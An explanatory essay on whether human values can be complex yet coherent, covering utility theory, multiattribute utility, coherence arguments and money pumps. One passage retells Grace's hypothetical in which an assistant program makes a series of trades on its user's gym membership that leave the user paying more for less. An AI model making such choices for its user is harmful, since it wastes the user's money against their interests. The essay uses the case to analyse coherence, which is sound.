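# Can human values be both complex and coherent? Individual utility functions, Arrow's theorem and group preferences

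## What do "complex" and "coherent" mean when said of values?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's values and beliefs bear on choice. Much of it concerns whether the many things a person cares about fit together well enough to yield one ranking of the options. Social choice theorists likewise ask whether the preferences of each member of a family, a committee or a country yield anything that deserves to be called the group's preference.

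The first claim at issue is that one person's values can be both complex and coherent, so that someone may care about friendship, truth, comfort and many other things and still rank her options consistently. The second is that a group's values cannot be coherent, however sensible its members are. Writers who hold this usually appeal to the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Both claims depend heavily on what "complex" and "coherent" mean, and everyday usage is too loose to settle their meanings.

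### Rankings and ordinal utility

The basic notion is the preference relation, which records, for each pair of options, whether an agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Cardiff to Amsterdam. Those three preferences make up her whole preference relation over the holidays, which doesn't include her reasons for them.

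Preferences are complete when, for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If the traveller prefers both Bangkok and Cardiff to Amsterdam but has no view on Bangkok against Cardiff, her preferences are incomplete. Having no view is different from being indifferent, which means judging the two holidays equally good. How easily preferences can be complete depends on what a preference is. Some economists identify preference with choice, which makes completeness almost automatic, because an agent who has to choose will choose something. Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better or more worth choosing, and a person may not have formed such a judgement about every pair.

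Preferences are transitive when, if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. A traveller who ranks Cardiff over Bangkok and Bangkok over Amsterdam must then rank Cardiff over Amsterdam. If she prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff instead, her preferences form a cycle, and she likes some other holiday better than whichever one she picks. (A standard complaint about cycles is that a trader could drain money from anyone who acts on them.)

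A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for preferred options. For the traveller with the orderly ranking, it could assign 1 to Amsterdam, 2 to Bangkok and 3 to Cardiff, or 0, 7 and 1,000. These are ordinal utilities, meaning that only their order matters, so any other numbers in the same order represent her preferences equally well.

When there are finitely many options, an ordinal utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. If they are, each option's score can be the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. For an agent who ranks Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam third, the scores are 3, 2 and 1. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is also at least as good as everything B is at least as good as, so A's score is at least as high as B's. If A is strictly better, its score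 is higher, because A counts towards its own score but not towards B's. Completeness ensures that the agent has a view on every pair the scores rank. Conversely, any two numbers can be compared and "greater than" has no cycles, so no utility function can represent preferences with a gap or a cycle.

The restriction to finite sets matters. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard counterexample, a ranking that goes by one quality and uses another only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then by their second. If both qualities vary continuously, the ranking is complete and transitive, but there are not enough real numbers to represent it.

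Economists once treated utility as a quantity of pleasure, and took people to prefer whatever gave them more of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure such a quantity accurately, and economists came to treat preference as the basic notion. On the modern view, which this section uses, Cardiff has more utility for a person because she prefers it, rather than the reverse.

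### Lotteries and cardinal utility

Ordinal utilities are of little use once outcomes are uncertain. If one gamble offers even chances of prizes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another offers even chances of prizes with utilities 0 and 5, their averages are 3 and 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 is permissible because it keeps the four prizes in the same order, but it changes the averages to 3 and 5. We therefore can't use the averages to tell which gamble the agent prefers.

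Frank Ramsey in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got round this by asking about lotteries, options that yield each of several prizes with a known probability. Suppose the traveller can choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. She will take Bangkok if the chance of Cardiff is tiny, and the lottery if Cardiff is nearly certain. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. This is also the lottery's expected utility, the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1).

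This procedure assumes that she values lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that her preferences must satisfy four axioms for that assumption to hold. The first two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries as well as sure things.

Continuity is the axiom that if Bangkok lies between Amsterdam and Cardiff in her ranking, some lottery over Amsterdam and Cardiff is exactly as good as Bangkok. It implies that no outcome is so terrible that she would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its probability. Many people feel that no chance of winning $10 is worth any risk of death, yet they accept a small risk of death when they cross a road to pick up a $10 bill they have dropped.

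Independence is the axiom that the choice between two lotteries does not depend on the parts they share. Suppose the traveller will go to Amsterdam if a coin lands tails, and can choose where she goes if it lands heads. If she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she must prefer the toss with Cardiff on heads, and this must still hold if the prize on tails is a week at home instead of Amsterdam. Continuity and independence both have critics, but neither is an arbitrary technical demand.

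The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes such that she prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. It assumes that she has preferences over every lottery built from the outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries, and that she treats these as equivalent to simple lotteries with the same overall chances. The reasoning extends the holiday example. Continuity implies that each outcome is as good as some lottery between the best outcome and the worst. Independence implies that she can replace each prize in a complicated lottery with the equivalent lottery of this kind and be no better or worse off. Every lottery therefore reduces to some chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, and she prefers the lottery that gives the best outcome a higher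 chance. That chance is the lottery's expected utility. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, gives a proof of the theorem that Lean 4, a computer proof assistant, has checked line by line.

The resulting numbers are cardinal utilities, which means they represent the relative sizes of the differences between options as well as their ranking. Only their zero and unit are arbitrary, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If Amsterdam and Cardiff are changed from 0 and 1 to 1 and 5, Bangkok must change from 0.75 to 4, so that it is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. On either scale, the difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the difference between Bangkok and Cardiff, and that ratio reflects which gambles the traveller would accept.

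The numbers do not allow comparisons between people. Two travellers may rank the three cities identically, and both may be indifferent at a chance of 3/4, even though one would love to visit Cardiff and the other merely finds it the least bad of the three. The theorem gives each of them a scale with an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, but no way to convert one scale into the other. This hardly matters for a single person, but it matters a great deal for a group.

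Values are coherent when the preferences that express them are complete and transitive and, where risk is involved, obey continuity and independence. These conditions restrict only the structure of preferences, so someone with monstrous or trivial values can meet them all.

### The complexity thesis

Human values are complex if no short rule reproduces their content. The precise version of this idea comes from writers on artificial intelligence, who wondered how to write down what people want. *Complexity of value*, a wiki entry on the rationality forum LessWrong, defines it as the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, since a one-line program prints them. For a million digits recorded from coin tosses,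 there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the digits themselves. According to the thesis, human values are more like the coin tosses.

Its defenders usually begin with a list by the American philosopher William Frankena. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* calls it one of the most comprehensive lists of intrinsic goods proposed. In *Ethics*, Frankena gives eighteen lines of things that might be good in themselves, apart from their consequences. They include life, health, pleasure, happiness, knowledge, beauty, virtue, friendship, the just distribution of goods, power, freedom, security, adventure and a good reputation.

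LessWrong presents the items on Frankena's list as things that many cultures and people seem to value. Frankena describes them more narrowly, as the candidates philosophers consider when they ask what it is rational to desire for its own sake. He says that the items overlap and that the list could include others. He also sees more unity in the list than its later users do, because he would keep each item only on the understanding that the experience of it is what is good. For example, he counts knowing a truth as good in itself, but not a truth that nobody knows.

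*Fake Utility Functions*, a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that human values are complex. He wrote it for people who believed they had found the one simple goal that a superintelligent machine would need. Yudkowsky argues that a mother's love for her daughter is not derived from some more basic aim. He holds that evolution left people with a great many separate desires, and that we should no more expect to compress them into a simple utility function than to compress a large computer file into ten bits.

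Some items on the list may only be means to others. Perhaps people want freedom only because it makes them happy. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, tests this by looking for other ways to get the supposed end and asking whether one would accept them. An agent that cared only about happiness and had enough power would have no use for freedom, and would produce a vast number of brains fixed at maximum happiness. Most people recoil from that outcome, which suggests that they value freedom for more than the happiness it brings.

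Frankena's list is only eighteen lines long, so its length alone cannot establish much. The argument for complexity depends on how much it takes to explain the individual words. In Arbital's example, someone tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to a machine. The machine first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive constant rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person living in a simulation. Each correction adds a fact missing from the earlier ones, and it is hard to see where the corrections would end.

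Arbital also offers a counting argument. Far fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes, so we should expect any attempt to reduce values to a slogan to fail. This seems to me the weaker support for the thesis, because the count applies to strings picked at random, and human values were not picked that way. At most it shows where the burden of proof lies. Arbital grants that the thesis cannot be settled for certain until we know what makes a value judgement correct.

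The thesis applies only to descriptions that stand on their own. "Do whatever people want" is a short instruction, but it refers to people, and the complexity remains in them. The thesis is also separate from the claim that values are fragile, meaning that leaving one small part out of a description would lead to a worthless result, just as dialing one wrong digit doesn't reach someone similar to your friend. Values could require a long description and still tolerate a few errors in it.

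### Complexity and value pluralism

Moral philosophers have an older debate that sounds like the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) defines value pluralism as the view that there are several distinct moral values, which don't reduce to one another or to a single "supervalue". Monists hold that there is only one ultimate value. A utilitarian who thinks friendship and knowledge matter only for the pleasure they bring is a monist.

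Pluralism is a claim about how many basic values there are, while the complexity thesis is about how much it takes to specify them. A philosopher who recognised exactly two basic values, each with a crisp definition, would be a pluralist with simple values. A monist who held that only worthwhile happiness matters might have complex values, because specifying which happiness is worthwhile could take a very long description. Pluralists would suspect that this monist really has several values under one name. Pluralism is also about what is in fact valuable, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about what human beings happen to care about.

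Pluralism does not settle whether values are coherent. Some pluralists think that distinct values make some pairs of options incomparable, meaning that neither option is better and the two are not equally good. If they are right, a person whose preferences follow her values will have gaps in her ranking. Others, including the philosopher James Griffin, deny that plurality leads to incomparability.

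### Length and fit

Values are complex if any full description of them must be long, and coherent if their rankings fit together. Even values that are simple to describe can be incoherent. Someone who prefers paper to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors has preferences that form a cycle. Complex values can also be coherent. If someone ranks ten thousand songs from worst to best in an order that follows no pattern, nothing much shorter than the full list would describe the ranking, but it compares every pair and contains no cycle. Showing that a person's values are complex therefore means showing that no short rule reproduces them, while showing that they are incoherent means finding two options the person cannot rank, a cycle of preferences, or a choice among lotteries that no utility function could explain.

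## Can one utility function hold many different values?

Someone ranking songs may go by a single feeling about each one, but ranking is harder when values conflict. Suppose a woman has three job offers and cares about pay, interesting work and friendship with her colleagues. She scores each job out of ten for each of these values.

| Job | Pay | Interest | Friendship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
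| A | 9 | 2 | 6 | 17 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 7 | 13 |

Each job comes first on one value. If she counts a point the same on every value, she can add up the scores and rank B first, A second and C last. She might instead decide that a point of pay is worth two points of anything else, or that a point of friendship is worth three.

| Weights on pay, interest, friendship | A | B | C | Ranking |
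|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 17 | 18 | 13 | B, A, C |
| 2, 1, 1 | 26 | 24 | 14 | A, B, C |
| 1, 1, 3 | 29 | 24 | 27 | A, C, B |
| 1, 3, 1 | 21 | 36 | 23 | B, C, A |
| 1, 2, 6 | 49 | 42 | 53 | C, A, B |
| 1, 4, 6 | 53 | 60 | 63 | C, B, A |

These weights produce every possible order of the three jobs, so the scores alone don't determine her choice. Each set of weights gives one consistent ranking, because it assigns each job a single total and totals cannot form a cycle. Counting the values as votes does produce a cycle from the same scores. With weighted totals, she can get a cycle only if she changes the weights between comparisons. For example, if she doubles the weight on pay to compare A with B, weights everything equally to compare B with C, and uses weights of 1, 2 and 6 to compare C with A, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

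A value pluralist can accept all this, because the totals show which combinations of pay, interest and friendship she prefers. Job B's total of 18 does not mean that the job contains 18 units of some further good that all three produce.

### What a weight means

A weight is a rate of exchange between points on two scales, so it has no meaning until we know what a point represents. If a ten-point pay scale runs from the lowest of the three salaries to the highest, each point represents a modest sum. If it runs from nothing to a billionaire's income, all three jobs get about the same score for pay, and pay hardly affects the ranking unless its weight is very large.

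A planning committee at Woodward-Clyde Consultants, a group of engineering firms, made this mistake in 1972. It divided its aims into twelve measures, such as retained earnings and the number of degrees per professional, and gave each a weight. In *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney (1975) lists four shortcomings of the exercise, starting with the committee's failure to explicitly consider the range of each measure when choosing its weights. The claim "pay matters more than friendship" has the same defect, because it could be true when comparing a large pay rise with a slight coolness among colleagues, but false when comparing a small rise with total isolation.

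### When values add up

Adding up the scores is legitimate only if the values do not interact in certain ways. The main condition is preferential independence, which *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) defines for attributes, the features of an option that matter to the person choosing. A set of attributes is preferentially independent of the others if the person's preferences among options that differ only in that set do not depend on the levels of the other attributes. For the woman with three offers, the pay she would give up for more interesting work must be the same whether her colleagues are friends or strangers.

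It is easy to see why a sum requires this. If two jobs offer the same friendship, the same number for friendship appears in both totals and cancels out, so it cannot affect which total is higher. The converse is harder to prove. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, give the theorem for three or more attributes. If a person's preferences are complete and transitive, and every set of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest, then her utility function can take the form

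U = f(pay) + g(interest) + h(friendship),

where f, g and h can be any functions, so a second $10,000 need not add as much as the first. The theorem also needs some technical conditions. Each attribute must matter, it must be possible to offset a change in one attribute exactly by a change in another, and no attribute can be infinitely more valuable than another.

With only two attributes, independence is not enough to guarantee additive utilities, and the preferences must also satisfy the Thomsen condition. Suppose someone choosing a job is indifferent between low pay with medium interest and medium pay with low interest, and also between medium pay with high interest and high pay with medium interest. If her utilities add, we can write each indifference as an equation, add the two equations and cancel the medium terms. She must then also be indifferent between low pay with high interest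 and high pay with low interest. If she isn't, her utilities are not additive, even if she always prefers more pay and more interest.

Some values can't be combined by addition. Suppose a man would rather work in the office than at home if his colleagues are his friends, and at home if they are not. An additive function would have to give the office a higher number than home to explain the first preference and a lower number to explain the second, which no set of weights can do. Yet his preferences are coherent. He could rank the office with friends first, then home with friends, home without friends, and the office without friends, and the utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 would represent that ranking.

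Keeney also found failures of independence at Woodward-Clyde. One arose when he and a vice-president of an affiliated firm considered splitting base pay into separate measures for senior principals, for junior principals and associates, and for candidates for associate. A plausible explanation is that people judge their pay partly by what their colleagues earn, so the value of a rise for one group depends on the pay of the others. Analysts can often restore independence by describing the options differently. The man who likes the office only when he has company could treat "where I work and with whom" as one attribute, and add its score to the score for pay.

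### The multiplicative form

Risk makes addition harder to justify. Suppose the woman faces two gambles on jobs with the same pay, each decided by a coin toss. The first gives her a job that is either best on both interest and friendship or worst on both. The second gives her a job that is best on one and worst on the other. Both gambles give her an even chance of the best level of interest and an even chance of the best level of friendship, so if her utilities add, she must be indifferent between them. Peter Fishburn's *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* shows that, conversely, utility is additive if a person is indifferent between all such pairs of gambles.

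Many people would not be. Someone who wants at least one good thing about her job will take the second gamble, while someone who thinks interesting work is wasted without friends to share it will take the first. Keeney and Raiffa, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, the standard textbook on such choices, use a multiplicative form that allows for both attitudes:

1 + kU = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) … (1 + kkₙuₙ).

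Here u₁ is the utility of the first attribute alone, on a scale from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and U is the utility of the whole option on the same kind of scale. The constant k₁ is the utility of an option that is best on the first attribute and worst on all the others. The constant k measures how the attributes interact. For two attributes, multiplying out the brackets gives

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + kk₁k₂u₁u₂.

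The first two terms are an ordinary weighted sum, and the third is the interaction. Suppose k₁ and k₂ are both 0.4. An option that is best on both attributes must have utility 1, so the interaction term must add 0.2, and k is 1.25. The attributes are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is present. The gamble on both or neither has an expected utility of 0.5, and the gamble on one or the other has 0.4. If k₁ and k₂ are both 0.7, the interaction term must subtract 0.4, k is about −0.82, and the attributes are substitutes. The gamble on one or the other is now better, by 0.7 to 0.5. When k₁ and k₂ sum to 1, there is no interaction, and the function is additive.

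The multiplicative form depends on a stronger condition, utility independence. An attribute is utility independent of the others if preferences among gambles on that attribute alone do not depend on the levels of the others. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, states that a utility function over three or more attributes must be additive or multiplicative if one attribute is utility independent of all the rest and each pair containing it is preferentially independent of the remaining attributes. For two attributes, it is enough that each is utility independent of the other.

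Keeney applied the two-attribute result to the preferences of the nurse who ordered blood for Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. She had to balance the risk of running short against the waste of letting blood expire. He checked that the independence conditions held for her, then derived a utility function that he thought represented her preferences reasonably well.

The multiplicative form lets one attribute change how much another matters, but not whether more of it is better or worse. It therefore cannot represent the man who wants to be in the office only when his friends are there. His preferences require an even more general function, which in the extreme case assigns a separate number to each combination of attribute levels.

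### How complexity grows without incoherence

A utility function this general can take many numbers to specify. Suppose the options are bundles of ten goods, each of which a person either has or lacks, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible bundles. If the empty bundle has utility 0, an additive function needs only ten numbers, one for each good. A multiplicative function needs an eleventh to describe the interaction. A function that gives each pair of goods its own interaction needs 45 more than the additive function, or 55 in total. A function with no restrictions may need a separate number for each of the 1,023 non-empty bundles.

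All of these functions are equally coherent. Even 1,023 numbers drawn at random give a complete and transitive ranking, and ranking gambles by the expected value of these numbers satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The random function is almost certainly complex, like a ranking of songs that follows no pattern. However, counting numbers is only a rough guide to complexity, since a simple formula could generate 1,023 numbers.

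With a hundred goods, an unrestricted utility function would need about 10³⁰ numbers, far more than a human brain could store. Human values must therefore have a lot of structure, even if no short rule captures them.

### Values that come first

Some people will not give up any amount of one value for any amount of another. Suppose a man ranks jobs by how honest they allow him to be, and looks at pay only to break ties. Honesty then has lexical, or dictionary-style, priority over pay. John Rawls gave basic liberties this priority over economic gains in his theory of justice. The man's ranking is coherent as long as it involves no risk.

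Suppose someone always puts honesty before pay. Whether a utility function can represent this preference depends on how finely honesty and pay can vary. If both come in whole points from 0 to 10, the function can give honesty a weight of 11 and pay a weight of 1. One extra point of honesty then outweighs the largest possible difference in pay.

If a person ranks jobs by how much honesty they allow, uses pay only to break ties, and both can take any value between 0 and 1, the ranking is Debreu's counterexample, and no utility function can represent it. At each level of honesty, the highest-paid job needs a higher utility than the lowest-paid one, so there is a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different levels of honesty cannot overlap, because any job that allows more honesty ranks above any job that allows less. Every gap contains at least one fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers),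 so each level of honesty would need its own fraction. This is impossible because there are more levels of honesty between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

Lexical priority also conflicts with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for risk. A man who gives honesty strict priority over pay ranks an honest, well-paid job first, an honest, badly paid job second and a dishonest job last. The continuity axiom requires him to be indifferent between the second job and some gamble between the first and third. But he would refuse every such gamble, even if the chance of getting the dishonest job were one in a billion. He can still rank the jobs coherently, but he violates the axioms if he applies his priority strictly to gambles.

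### Does all behaviour maximise some utility function?

If utility functions can accommodate so many kinds of value, the claim that a person has one may seem empty. Rohin Shah raised this objection in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* against writers who took theorems about expected utility to show that advanced AI systems would pursue goals. He argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates his point with a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. Its twitching maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the creature does in each situation, given the whole history of the world up to then, and 0 to anything else.

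Describing the options more finely can also explain away an apparent cycle in someone's preferences. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has spent money to end up where she started, but she may have wanted to visit Paris. If we can describe the options as finely as we like, any sequence of choices can count as consistent.

This is logically correct, and *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts it. Grace answers that coherence constrains behaviour together with the preferences that produce it. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to evening-only use. The user now pays $6 a week, $1 more than at the start, and still cannot attend morning classes. An observer could suppose that the program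 likes agreeing to offers. But if it wants a good membership and wants to save money, and weighs these aims differently in different comparisons, it is incoherent by its own standards and has a reason to change.

Grace admits that it is not obvious what inside a creature would count as its preferences. To show that the idea of inner preferences makes sense, she describes two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to stay, while the other cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument. She also points out that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, but coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out.

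Her reply succeeds where we have evidence about preferences besides the behaviour we want to explain. We usually have such evidence for people, since they can tell us what they were choosing between and why. Once we have settled which differences between options matter to someone, coherence becomes a demanding condition. Ten options form 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, ways to prefer one option in each pair. Only 3,628,800 of these, fewer than one in nine million, are rankings, and the rest all contain cycles.

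A utility function also has empirical content if it predicts choices beyond those used to construct it. Keeney describes an experiment in which Yntema and Klem asked twenty US Air Force pilots how safe it would be to land with different combinations of cloud ceiling, visibility and fuel left at touchdown. The researchers built a utility function for each pilot, then asked him to choose the safer situation in each of forty pairs and compared his choices with those the function implied. They judged the results satisfactory. The experiment covered a narrow professional judgement with only three attributes, so it provides little evidence about whether a function could capture everything a pilot cares about. But a pilot's choices could have contradicted his function, which is impossible for the twitching creature because its function assigns 1 to whatever it does.

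### Reflection and the cost of coherence

Yudkowsky argues that human values are complex because evolution left people with many separate desires. Some critics object that people can have a desire without endorsing it. Few people regard a weakness for gambling as one of their values, and someone who thought hard about boredom might conclude that she has no reason to want a future in which she still gets bored. If people rejected enough of their desires on reflection, their remaining values might be simple, perhaps some form of utilitarianism.

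Defenders of complexity reply that many desires give people a reason to keep them. A mother who loves her daughter will not decide on reflection to stop. This shows that such desires may last, but not that they deserve to, since prejudices also resist reflection. A better reply is that the supposedly simple values people might reach through reflection are not very simple. A utilitarian must decide what counts as pleasure, whether two identical minds count twice, whether to maximise the total or the average, and how to compare infinitely large worlds. Even so, the answers might be much shorter to state than a full account of human desires.

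The result may also depend on where a person starts. Someone who distrusts arbitrary desires will discard some that a person afraid of losing them would keep. Until there is reason to think both people would end up with the same values, the complexity thesis is better supported as a claim about the values people have now than about those they would keep.

The opposite worry is that people would lose too much by becoming coherent. On this view, human values are responses to particular situations and don't come from a fixed ranking of states of the world. A man may be ruthless at chess and gentle with his children. He should refuse a pill that would turn him into an agent with a single fixed goal, because it would destroy most of what he cares about.

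That is a good reason to refuse the pill, but a utility function can take context into account. The man who likes the office only when his friends are there has preferences that vary with the situation, and four numbers represent them. A ranking can favour ruthlessness in chess and gentleness at home. Preferences have to change only when they really conflict, and the change may be small. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can remove the cycle by reversing any one of the three preferences.

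Grace expects most repairs to be modest like this. In her example, a creature is indifferent to trading anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one. She thinks it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a desire to ride a dolphin. She does not claim there is one right way to make such repairs, and she leaves open whether an incoherent agent should want to make them at all. Nothing in the cycle itself determines which preference to reverse, and a person may have good reasons for all three.

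## Must a rational person be able to rank everything?

Coherent preferences must contain no cycles and no gaps, where a gap is a pair of options that a person neither ranks nor considers equally good. Someone can meet either requirement without meeting the other. The usual argument for both is that people who violate them will lose things they value, but this argument is much stronger against cycles than against gaps.

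### The money pump

A cycle of preferences can seem reasonable to the person who has it. Edward's *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples* gives an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who imagines choosing among three flats she can afford.

| Flat | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | Garden | 5 minutes |
| B | 70 m² | Skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
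| C | 100 m² | Brick wall | 30 minutes |

She prefers B to A for its size and view, C to B for its size and shorter commute, and A to C for its view and shorter commute. In each comparison, two advantages outweigh one drawback.

Suppose she lives in flat A, and a landlord who owns all three flats lets her swap for $1 a time. She pays $1 to move from A to B, $1 to move from B to C, and $1 to move from C back to A. She is now in her old flat with $3 less, and she still prefers B to A, so she has a reason to go round again. This argument, called the money pump, goes back to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. It assumes each swap is worth at least $1 to her, but the landlord can charge less if it isn't, since someone who prefers one flat to another should be willing to pay something to swap.

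A cycle can do harm even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Edward also describes Warren Quinn's case of a patient who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has settings from 0 to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between adjacent settings. Each day he may move up one setting for £10,000, and each day he accepts. By the end he has £10 million and is at the maximum current, and he would rather be back at 0 with no money.

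### Foresight and refusal

Someone who knows all the landlord's offers in advance can avoid losing $3. If she moved to flat C, she would then pay to return to A. Swapping B for C would therefore eventually put her back in A, so she refuses because she prefers B to A. She pays $1 to move from A to B and stays there.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a defence of the axioms of expected utility theory, Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard money pump. Włodek Rabinowicz had already designed a pump that works despite foresight, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, where a persistent exploiter keeps making offers. But that pump has to assume that the victim would still trust her own future rationality after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz removed this assumption in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), and Gustafsson's book relies on a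 pump of this kind.

Applied to the flats, it begins with the tenant in A. The landlord tells her that she can pay $1 now to stay in A and end the matter. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for C free of charge, and if she refuses that too, he will offer to swap A for B free of charge. She knows all this and reasons backwards:

- At the last offer she would take B, because she prefers it to A.
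- At the middle offer she would therefore be choosing between C and B, and would take C.
- At the first offer she is therefore choosing between C and staying in A with $1 less. She prefers A, so she pays.

She has paid for something she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. Since no offers follow her payment, the argument doesn't depend on any assumption about what she would do after a mistake. Gustafsson adds that if small changes in her wealth don't affect her preferences, a longer series of offers can make her pay more than $1,000,000.

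She might instead decide at the outset to refuse every offer and stick to that. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice and saw it as cooperation between a person's present and future selves. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) calls its psychological feasibility a fundamental problem. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of the idea and rejects them all. If she turns down flat B at the last offer while still preferring it to A, she acts against her own preference. If making the plan changes her preferences so that she no longer prefers B, she has escaped by getting rid of the cycle, which the argument was meant to show she should do. She might also say that she cares about not being exploited, so that "A, after paying for it" is worse than "A with $1 less". Gustafsson replies that she knows she would not end up keeping A for free, so losing the chance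 to keep it is a sunk cost and should not influence her.

These replies depend on the principle that a rational choice takes account only of the options still open. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, questions why a person should have to ignore what she has already done. The economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden, in *On money pumps*, prove that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to pumps, without passing up opportunities for gain. So a person can avoid exploitation without an orderly ranking. But the tenant can do so only by overriding or changing one of her preferences among the flats, or by adding a concern with the history of her choices.

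Gustafsson claims that preferences are irrational if, in some possible situation, they would lead a well-informed person to pay for what she could have for free. He does not claim that such landlords are common, or that people with cyclic preferences tend to end up poor.

### From cycles to ties

Transitivity requires more than the absence of cycles of strict preference. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic money pump argument does not address the other ways of violating it. In Gustafsson's example, a person can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, but she can tell one from three and prefers three. She is indifferent between one and two and between two and three, but not between one and three, so her preferences are intransitive even though they contain no cycle of strict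 preference.

Small charges turn these indifferences into a cycle of preferences. Suppose one lump of sugar is free, two lumps cost a cent and three cost two cents. She prefers one lump to two, because they taste the same to her and one is cheaper, and she prefers two to three for the same reason. If the sweeter taste of three lumps is worth more than two cents to her, she also prefers three to one, and the landlord's trick will work on her.

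This conversion works only if any disadvantage, however small, breaks the tie, as it does when someone is exactly indifferent between two options. In some choices, a small disadvantage doesn't break the tie.

### The small-improvement argument

Suppose a woman could become a lawyer on $80,000 a year or a clarinettist on $20,000. She thinks hard about both careers and judges neither to be better. If she considered them equally good, raising the lawyer's salary to $90,000 would make her prefer law. She does prefer law on $90,000 to law on $80,000, but she still judges neither law nor music to be the better career. So she neither prefers one of the original careers nor considers them equally good, which leaves a gap in her ranking.

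No single utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to assign different numbers to the two law jobs and also assign the clarinet the same number as each of them.

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) names several theorists, including Leonard Savage and Robert Aumann, who deny that rationality requires completeness. Having to choose would not give the woman a ranking, since she may pick law on one occasion and music on another. Her response to the raise shows that she isn't indifferent between them. When someone can't rank two options, there may also be room for the wording of the choice to affect which one they pick. Sher and McKenzie (2022), in *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, note that the rule against letting descriptions affect choice presupposes complete preferences.

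Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. On his view, completeness does not require anyone to hold millions of opinions at once, and a pair of options the woman hasn't thought about yet is not in itself a gap in her preferences. Her preferences are incomplete because she has compared two options and produced no ranking.

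Perhaps one career is better and she can't tell which, in which case she still couldn't tell after a small raise. Philosophers who think ignorance isn't the full explanation disagree about what the gap in her ranking is.

Joseph Raz thought that careers such as law and playing the clarinet are incomparable. In his view, the reasons of someone choosing between them don't settle which to pick, and she makes no mistake by picking either.

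Ruth Chang thinks the careers are comparable after all. She starts with a dismal law career that is clearly worse than the musical one and improves it in small steps until it becomes the good law career. She argues that a small improvement cannot make two comparable options incomparable, so the good law career must still be comparable with the musical one. Since it is not better, worse or equally good, she concludes that the two stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". The weak point is the assumption about small steps, because similar reasoning would show that a man cannot go bald by losing one hair at a time.

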